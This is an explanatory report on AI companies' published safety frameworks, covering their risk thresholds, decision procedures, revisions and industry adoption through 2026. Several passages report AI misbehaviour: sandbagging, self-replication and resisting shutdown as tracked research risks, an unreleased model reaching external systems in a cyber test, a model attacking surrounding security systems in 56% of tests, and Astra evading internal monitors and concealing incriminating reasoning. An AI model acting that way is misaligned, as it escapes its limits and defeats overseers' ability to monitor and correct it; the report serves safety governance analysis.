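# Company-published AI safety frameworks offered for other companies to adopt: what they have achieved and where they fall short

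## What does it mean to publish a safety framework for rivals to adopt?

A safety framework sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for catastrophic risk, and which safeguards it will put in place before training or releasing anything more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with the Frontier Safety Framework. No law required these documents when they appeared.

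Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted other companies to adopt frameworks like theirs. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for such policies and said the company would like every frontier developer to adopt one. The Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) encouraged the rest of the industry to take up similar approaches. Wider adoption matters because a company that spends time and money on safeguards protects the public only against its own models. If a competitor releases an equally capable model without them, much of the danger remains. Much of a framework's value therefore depends on whether it can lead that competitor to adopt safeguards too.

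### Frontier developers and catastrophic risks

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability, which keeps rising. When OpenAI described its plans in October 2023, it used "frontier" for models more capable than the most advanced ones then in existence, so the frameworks cover models that nobody has built yet as well as those already on sale.

These frameworks cover harms on the scale of mass death or enormous economic damage. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, spread or improve itself without human direction. OpenAI dealt with biased and false answers in other parts of its safety work. Each category had a scale from "low" to "critical". On the weapons scale, a model reached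 "high" if it would let someone with an introductory university course in biology create a known threat. On the autonomy scale, "critical" included a model that could copy itself and survive outside the company's control.

METR (called ARC Evals in 2023), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, helped design the RSP idea. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) considers a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a bioweapon. The developer would need to stop users from getting that help and to protect the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the restrictions. METR expected the same abilities to bring real benefits, for instance in medical research, and thought a developer that managed both protections could keep offering the model.

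OpenAI later put figures on the harm in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, a separate document written with legal requirements in mind. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the definition covers foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. These figures may not apply to the Preparedness Framework, because the *Frontier Governance Framework* allows it to define catastrophic risk differently.

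### Promises, standards and laws

A safety framework is a public promise that no law requires and no outside body can enforce, and the company that made it can rewrite it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models reached external systems during a cybersecurity test.

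A standard is a specification that several organisations share, so an outsider can measure all of them against the same text. Like a company's own framework, a standard can be voluntary. In 2026 OpenAI promised to work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents. A law, unlike a framework or a voluntary standard, binds companies that never agreed to it.

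OpenAI now sets out its voluntary commitments and its legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) introduced the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The company also kept its Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, and it could drop those extra practices without breaking a rule.

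The frameworks had precedents. In June 2022 Microsoft publicly released its Responsible AI Standard, a set of requirements for its own product teams, so that others could learn from it. Despite its title, it was one company's policy in the sense used here. In July 2023 the White House announced a joint set of voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust from OpenAI and other leading developers. In it, several companies promised to test their models for self-replication, a risk that the frameworks later covered.

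### Three kinds of offer

A whole framework is the most ambitious thing a company can offer its rivals, and also the loosest. When OpenAI encouraged others to adopt "similar approaches", it left them to choose their own risks, capability thresholds (the levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards) and safeguards, so a company could accept the invitation with a far weaker document. METR tried to say what a good framework contains, asking for limits on dangerous capability, protections suited to them, tests that give early warning, a planned response if capability advances faster than protection, and a way for outsiders to see whether the company keeps its word. It has also written example drafts, including one for companies not yet at the frontier, though METR's *Published company policies* describes these as illustrations and not as recommendations.

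A company can instead offer a single practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. He cites banking as a model, where supervisors sometimes work among a bank's staff. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei committed Anthropic to the practice without waiting for other developers and called on governments to require it of them.

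OpenAI made a similar offer that month. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will disclose unintended behaviour by its models, and it came with six reports of such behaviour. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes the company's hope that this would be "a first step" towards industry standards, which did not yet exist. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a rival has adopted a practice like this, since they can see whether it publishes such reports, but it is harder to tell whether the reports are complete.

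The newest kind of offer is a threshold meant for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. Developers would pass each successive threshold only after showing they had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. They wanted the safeguards for the first threshold to centre on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They gave no figure for any threshold and named no body that would decide when a company had reached one.

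This third offer requires more of rivals than the others do. A company can get some benefit from publishing a framework or letting in evaluators even if no other company does the same. But if it stops at a threshold while its competitors carry on, it loses ground to them, and the world still gets the more capable models. OpenAI gave this as its reason for wanting shared standards, saying it was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers worked to comparable standards. It cited its September decision to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

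### What the designers wanted

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the RSP idea and pitch it to companies. In 2026, he said the idea had three goals.

One aim was to force work on safeguards. Once a company has said publicly that a model with a certain ability is unsafe to train without a certain protection, it has a strong reason to get that protection ready. According to Karnofsky, the pressure comes mostly from the embarrassment of missing a target that the company itself has linked to safety, so the promise can work even if the company could break it.

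He also wanted companies to try out practices that law could later require. Legislators find it easier to demand something when several large developers already do it and can say what it costs. Anthropic still makes a similar argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets proposed principles for legislation next to the voluntary steps the company has taken towards them.

The remaining goal was shared knowledge of the risks. Many people were already testing models for dangerous abilities in 2023. Karnofsky hoped that frameworks would tie those tests to specific accounts of how harm could occur, giving companies, governments and researchers a common view of whether models were becoming dangerous.

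This is a retrospective account from an interested party. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the 2026 revision of its RSP. In *We're not ready*, an October 2023 essay, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. But what METR published in 2023 supports his account of the first two goals. METR argued that an RSP would show developers which protections to work on first, and it called voluntary policies a testbed for later regulation. It came closest to the goal of shared knowledge when it argued that people who fear AI and people who think the fear premature could both accept a policy that bases decisions on test results. METR added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

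### Why readers expected a pause

Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. He did not think it good for a responsible company to slow down alone, and none of the three goals required it to. In the 2023 post, METR already allowed a developer to continue if it thought its rivals' work unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways to prevent the danger. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

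Many readers nevertheless took RSPs for a promise to stop, with good reason. METR asked whether a developer was prepared to pause if its protections fell behind, and suggested that a policy might commit to an indefinite pause for the most extreme capabilities. Anthropic described its commitment to pause training or delay release as perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. OpenAI's framework barred further development of any model that still scored "critical" with its safeguards in place.

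People also read the new policies in light of an open letter from earlier in 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a halt to training the largest models. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), an index page on the forum LessWrong, where much of the discussion took place, lists a post of 14 October titled "RSPs are pauses done right". Karnofsky wrote *We're not ready* partly because people were asking him whether he favoured a pause. That same month METR reworded its post because readers worried that it seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global one.

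The companies had promised to stop if their safeguards fell behind. They had not promised to bring about a general halt, which Amodei writes made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. So the absence of a pause does not by itself show that the frameworks failed. It is more awkward for Anthropic than for the idea of frameworks in general, because Anthropic advertised the conditional promise, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave.

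### What counts as adoption

When people say that a rival has "adopted" a framework, they may mean that the rival published its own document, copied the original framework's contents, or changed its conduct. Each claim requires a different kind of evidence.

It is easiest to establish whether a company has published a framework. AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)* records that other companies followed Anthropic with their own versions under various names. METR keeps an index of them and warns that inclusion does not mean it endorses their substance. Finding out whether a company copied the content requires comparing the texts for the same risk categories, thresholds or rules. Even close resemblance leaves some doubt about who influenced whom, because METR advised several parties at once and the companies drew on the same research.

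Changes in conduct are the hardest to establish and matter most for safety. A company changes its conduct when it does something it otherwise would not have done, such as delaying a release or spending more on security. Outsiders seldom see such decisions, and when they do, a new law or an alarming incident may explain the change as well as a rival's example does.

The responses to Amodei's essay show that rivals can endorse a practice well before they act on it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed with him and said OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right" but did not commit to any practice. Altman's statement is adoption only in words until evaluators are working inside OpenAI and can see what they need to.

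Karnofsky's goals depend on different kinds of adoption. Published documents can add to shared knowledge even if the companies that publish them change little else. But safeguards improve only if companies change what they do, and legislators learn little about the cost or feasibility of a practice that nobody has carried out.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **19 September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's general account of the idea follows a week later.
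- **18 December 2023:** OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework and encourages others to adopt similar approaches.
- **May 2024:** Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul the same month, a group of companies promise to publish frameworks of their own.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic releases version 3.0 of its policy, which drops the commitment to pause unilaterally.
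- **September 2026:** Amodei commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI publishes its framework for reporting misalignment.
- **30 November 2026:** OpenAI proposes capability thresholds for the whole industry.

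## How does a preparedness framework work?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a procedure for deciding whether work on a model may go ahead. The company chooses a few risks to track, sets capability thresholds for each, tests its models against them, and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The current text is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. Most of its content goes back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, but it had apparently not appeared by early December.

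### Choosing which risks to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only what the company calls severe harm, meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. That is a far higher bar than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in its Frontier Governance Framework. An ability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures at every release the framework covers, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

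- It is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- It is measurable, so that OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
- It is severe under the definition above.
- It is net new. Without frontier AI, nobody could produce the same outcome at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so that people suffer the harm at once or have no feasible way to prevent it after the triggering event.

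OpenAI found that three areas meet all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. AI self-improvement means the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

An ability can be very dangerous and still fail the second criterion because nobody yet knows how to test for it well. OpenAI puts such abilities into five Research Categories, where it promises to study the threat and develop tests. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Another is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than in real use. A third, autonomous replication and adaptation, covers a model that could survive, copy itself and resist shutdown. The other two are undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model,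 and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons here partly because governments keep the key information classified, so a private company cannot fully study the danger.

A Research Category has no High or Critical threshold, but it can still affect a decision. For example, if OpenAI finds that a model is sandbagging, it plans either to find a test that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

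### What High and Critical require

Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented route to such harm.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
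| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

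When a model reaches High, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and must protect it with stronger security during development. These requirements vary by category. In biology, the company needs safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own, before it uses the model widely inside the company. In self-improvement, High triggers only the security requirement. OpenAI treats that level as the point by which it should have made significant progress on the much larger investments that Critical would require.

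At the Critical level, the requirements apply during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model. In all three categories, the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text does not contain that standard, and its appendix of example safeguards covers High models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model went beyond High.

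OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated the company's Astra model Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model two days later, while the 2025 text of its framework was still in force. By then it had described strict controls for Astra, including isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights and constant monitoring. It is open to argument whether controls devised for one model amount to the standard that the framework called for, because the text does not say what specifying a standard involves.

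### From test results to a decision

The procedure covers any new or changed deployment that could plausibly cross a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. This includes every frontier model meant for public release, much more capable agents that only employees will use, and changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights.

Testing starts with what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and give it the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. If the automated results need checking,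 the company can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an independent evaluation, or red-teaming (experts trying to make the model do harm).

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. After reviewing the report, the group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive.

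If the model has crossed a threshold, the group needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. Staff list the ways this deployment could lead to severe harm, match safeguards to each one, give evidence that the safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. For misuse, they can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misalignment, they can argue that the model cannot do the harm by itself, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that people and other AI systems would stop it, or that it has no access to the systems it would need. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

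The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and it can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word. Only OpenAI's board has power over the chief executive in this process. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and report suspected violations. Outside experts take part when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testing is available, but they have no vote.

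The arrangement also depends on the staff who do the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 (cited in Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

Under the 2023 version, which OpenAI called a beta, the company rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, once without safeguards and once with them. It could deploy a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop a model further only if that rating was high or lower.

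In 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, which it said had played no practical part in its work. It also stopped scoring models with their safeguards in place, a method it now called flawed. A model trained to refuse will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, but someone who gets around the refusals may still be able to obtain that knowledge. So OpenAI now measures the model's ability without refusals and examines each safeguard separately. This is a better approach, but it made the rule for release less definite. The beta required safeguards to bring a model's score down to medium, while the current text requires them to make the risk small enough in OpenAI's own judgment.

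The list of risks changed too. OpenAI removed persuasion because, in its view, it did not fit the definition of severe harm and many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion by limiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, by investigating misuse, and through the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. OpenAI also split the old category of model autonomy. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and self-replication became Research Categories because OpenAI thought its account of those threats was too immature for closer tracking. As a result, the current text has no separate threshold for self-replication, which could earn a model a critical score under the beta.

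The new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives more attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which the beta had covered in a single sentence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading published soon after, welcomed this change and found the new structure more sensible. But the proposed safeguards against misalignment seemed inadequate to the critic, who noted that cybersecurity was the only category in which reaching High triggered them.

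The planned rewrite would go further in that direction. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the new framework would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current practice in three stages: containing models during research, testing their alignment and watching them closely during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment once the public has access. That document may indicate the shape of the next version, but it does not replace the framework.

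### A worked example: ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a tool that could gather data, fill in spreadsheets and book travel for users. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had rated High for biological risk.

Biology was already a Tracked Category, so OpenAI had a threshold to apply, which was whether the agent could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Under the framework, staff should start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. OpenAI had already started by June 2025, when it described the protections it was building as its models approached the High threshold in biology.

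OpenAI's biology tests at that time followed the five stages of making a biological weapon: forming the initial idea, obtaining the agent, multiplying it, preparing it and releasing it. They covered practical matters, such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure, and whether a model could use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, carried out its own biological evaluations and red-teaming.

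In the tests, the agent did about as well as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released that April without a High rating. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High anyway, as a precaution.

Better scores on the same tests would not have removed the uncertainty, because the threshold concerns what a person with little training could produce with the model's help, while most of the tests measure whether the model answers questions correctly. Someone who has a correct answer about a laboratory problem may still lack the skill or equipment to use it. To measure how much the model helps, researchers would have to watch novices attempt comparable but harmless laboratory work with and without it, which is slow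 and expensive.

The rating meant OpenAI needed High-standard security and safeguards against misuse before release. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two automated monitors. One quickly identified conversations about biology, and the other examined the model's answers in those conversations more carefully and could block them. OpenAI also ran a bounty programme for people who found ways round the biological safeguards.

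*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological security, praised the decision as an example for other developers. It cited the cautious rating, the detailed system card and the extensive outside testing, but left open whether the framework would prevent misuse while allowing beneficial work.

OpenAI's argument for safety changed with this release. In version 2, three months earlier, it had said that its models had so far been safe to deploy in the tracked areas because they were not capable enough to do severe harm. After July it could no longer rely on that argument in biology, and the public's protection depended on whether the refusals and monitors worked. OpenAI took the same precaution with later products, giving the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating in nearly the same words, again without definitive evidence.

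### Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted whole models into levels, based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Such a model might give some instructions for a bioweapon, but they would be too unreliable to be of much use or no better than what a search engine would provide. Anthropic placed its own models at the time in ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed low-level autonomous abilities.

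Each level had its own safeguards. For ASL-3, Anthropic promised security strong enough that criminals and other attackers without state backing would be unlikely to steal the model weights. It also promised to release such a model only if expert red-teamers found no meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. If a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

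OpenAI's current framework rates each area separately, so a model can be High in biology but below High in cybersecurity, and each rating has its own safeguards. Anthropic's levels were easier for outsiders to remember and check, but a single dangerous ability could raise the whole model's level.

The two companies also chose different times to test. OpenAI mainly tests just before deployment, but it can test earlier if it foresees a severe risk during development. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and every three months to catch later improvements. That schedule is better suited to finding a dangerous model before anyone plans to sell it.

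Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest in the company's governance. OpenAI's chief executive decides on changes to its framework, as with decisions about models, and the board can reverse those decisions.

Neither document specified safeguards for the most dangerous models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels undefined but promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. OpenAI described Critical abilities in 2025 but put off describing the safeguards for them. Waiting was sensible because nobody knew in 2023 what protections such a model would need or which would be possible. But it meant that each company would write its strictest rules later, when it might already have a valuable model on hold until they were written. Anthropic has since revised its policy several times,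 most extensively in version 3 of February 2026.

### Google DeepMind's current framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in its fourth version, 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. Like OpenAI's framework, it sets thresholds in each area of risk. It calls these Critical Capability Levels and places them where a model could pose severe risk unless the company adds protections. The term covers any capability threshold that calls for a response, so OpenAI's High threshold would qualify as well as its Critical one.

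Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas and a tougher security standard, Security Level 2+. It also merged misalignment and the automation of AI research, which DeepMind had treated as separate areas.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The companies had access to much the same research but disagreed about whether this danger belongs in a framework for severe harm.

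DeepMind assesses a model with tests meant to give warning before the model reaches a threshold. Staff then identify the risks, analyse the model's abilities more broadly, and state explicitly whether they find the risk acceptable. At the equivalent step, OpenAI's advisory group judges whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk.

DeepMind has published less about who makes that decision. Version 3.1 of its framework was the first to include a section on governance, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, judged the section thin. The review considered the update an improvement overall, mainly because of the new levels and security standard, but objected that the framework still relied on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. DeepMind says it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate". OpenAI gives outsiders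 no more power, but it names the people who can overrule one another.

### Where judgement enters

OpenAI's rating of Astra shows that many decisions lie between a model's score and the result, although a threshold sounds like a mechanical rule in which a certain score triggers safeguards.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the test material had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had the model attack a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

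This is strong evidence of skill, but the threshold refers to unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many" hardened critical systems, and the expert work OpenAI described publicly involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI judged the findings sufficient, which was probably the cautious choice. Another developer could have read the threshold more narrowly and rated the same model High.

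On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It tightened security and paused the work that did not yet meet the new requirements, and it confirmed the Critical rating about three weeks later. The framework has no category for "cannot rule out". The advisory group can only say that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more evidence. With both ChatGPT Agent and Astra, OpenAI chose to apply safeguards while the evidence was incomplete.

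This practice protects the public when tests are poor, because doubt leads to more safeguards. It also makes the ratings harder to interpret, since a High rating may mean that a model has a dangerous ability or only that the company could not rule one out. Readers have to check the system card to find out which. The framework does not require OpenAI to resolve doubts this way. A company under more commercial pressure could demand definitive evidence before applying costly safeguards, and cite its test results in support.

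The hardest judgement is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. OpenAI gives no acceptable probability of disaster and no minimum success rate for its safeguards. It describes its appendix of example safeguards as illustrative and warns against treating it as a checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its safeguards sections set no level of assurance.

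OpenAI's approach has some merit. Many of the techniques are still experimental, and a tool used by a few vetted researchers needs different safeguards from a product open to everyone. A fixed refusal rate could also encourage a company to choose easy test questions. But the framework could account for these concerns and still require OpenAI to state, for each release, how much risk it considers acceptable and how confident it is that the real risk is lower.

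When testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other safeguards for the requests Astra didn't refuse, such as software that detects abuse and tighter limits for suspicious accounts. In a test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

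OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reported less reassuring findings. Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to, and it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. The company had considered this evidence together and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. Someone else could reach the opposite conclusion from the same figures, and neither side could prove its case from the text of the framework.

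## Who has adopted one, and what did they copy?

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the texts. Nine are American or belong to American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the chip maker NVIDIA, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. The other three are the South Korean internet company Naver, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. METR listed none from China or the European Union.

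### From one company to twelve

Adoption was slow for the first year. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted only four frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic.

Most of the growth came in the following six months. By mid-March 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had eleven entries, including a draft from xAI, and NVIDIA published its framework later that month. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of all the frameworks in 2025. METR counted twelve frameworks in both March and December, though several companies revised theirs in between.

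The smaller adopters adapted the idea to their own circumstances. G42 tracks only biological threats and cyberattacks, but its framework sets up a governance board that includes risk and legal officers. G42 also promises a yearly external audit and says it will give the government of the United Arab Emirates more detail than it gives the public. Under Naver's framework, the company's board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions.

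Cohere's framework differs most from the original. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. It explicitly excludes nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because Cohere considers research into those dangers still too immature. Cohere has therefore adopted a framework in name, but it omits most of the dangers that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs to prevent.

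### The Seoul commitments

All twelve companies had also promised to publish a framework by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, with sixteen signatories. Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, contains eight commitments. Signatories agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose the thresholds and what they would do when a model reached one. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if nothing could keep the risk below the threshold. They had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted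 in February 2025.

Eight of the twenty signatories missed the deadline and had still not published a policy late in 2025. Six had produced nothing that METR could list: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, the American company Inflection AI, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. METR grouped IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither had written a policy on catastrophic risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is stricter and counts all eight as having failed to honour the commitment.

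Two of the best-known Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that neither they nor Zhipu (now Z.ai) had published a framework. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full one.

The institute's panel of seven reviewers gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F for their safety frameworks, but gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had none, a D-minus. The institute said the D-minus mostly reflected Chinese regulation. Developers who answer to a regulator may see less point in a voluntary document. The panel called it "complete passivity" to leave the most serious dangers to government guidance.

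### What caused the spread

The Paris summit deadline best explains the timing. Companies had published four frameworks by September 2024 and eleven by a month after the summit, but added only one more in the rest of 2025. The companies that never signed have not published frameworks.

Even so, the promise may have changed fewer plans than this pattern suggests. If only companies that already meant to publish chose to sign, publishers and signatories would overlap even if the commitments had no effect. The eight companies that signed but did not publish show that signing was not enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published before the summit, and Magic published before it signed, so none of the four can have published because it had accepted the deadline.

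It is difficult to tell whether companies were copying each other or keeping their Seoul promise, because governments had already borrowed the companies' idea. In October 2023, about a month after Anthropic released its policy, Britain asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it was hosting that November. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out nine practices for developers to consider. The first, "Responsible Capability Scaling", was described much as Anthropic and METR had described their versions. Developers would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each, and be ready to pause if the safeguards were missing. The Seoul commitments have the same structure, so when Amazon and Microsoft published frameworks to meet the Seoul deadline, they were also indirectly following Anthropic's example.

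It is harder to tell what prompted OpenAI's framework. The first version appeared three months after Anthropic's policy and seven weeks after Britain's request, so either could have influenced it, or OpenAI may already have been working on something similar.

METR's influence is easier to see in the text of companies' frameworks than in their timing. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung credit METR with a crucial role in popularising frameworks. METR directly helps developers that are considering one and supplies text they can start from. A sample framework from METR (2025) is written in the first person plural, ready for a company to adopt, and uses the European Union's term "systemic risks" for the dangers it covers.

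The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, has played a similar role. Its six members in June 2025 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all had frameworks, but all six had also signed at Seoul, so membership gives no separate evidence about why they published. Some of the Forum's advice came too late for the first round. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* dates its brief on thresholds to 7 February 2025, when companies working to the Paris deadline had only days left.

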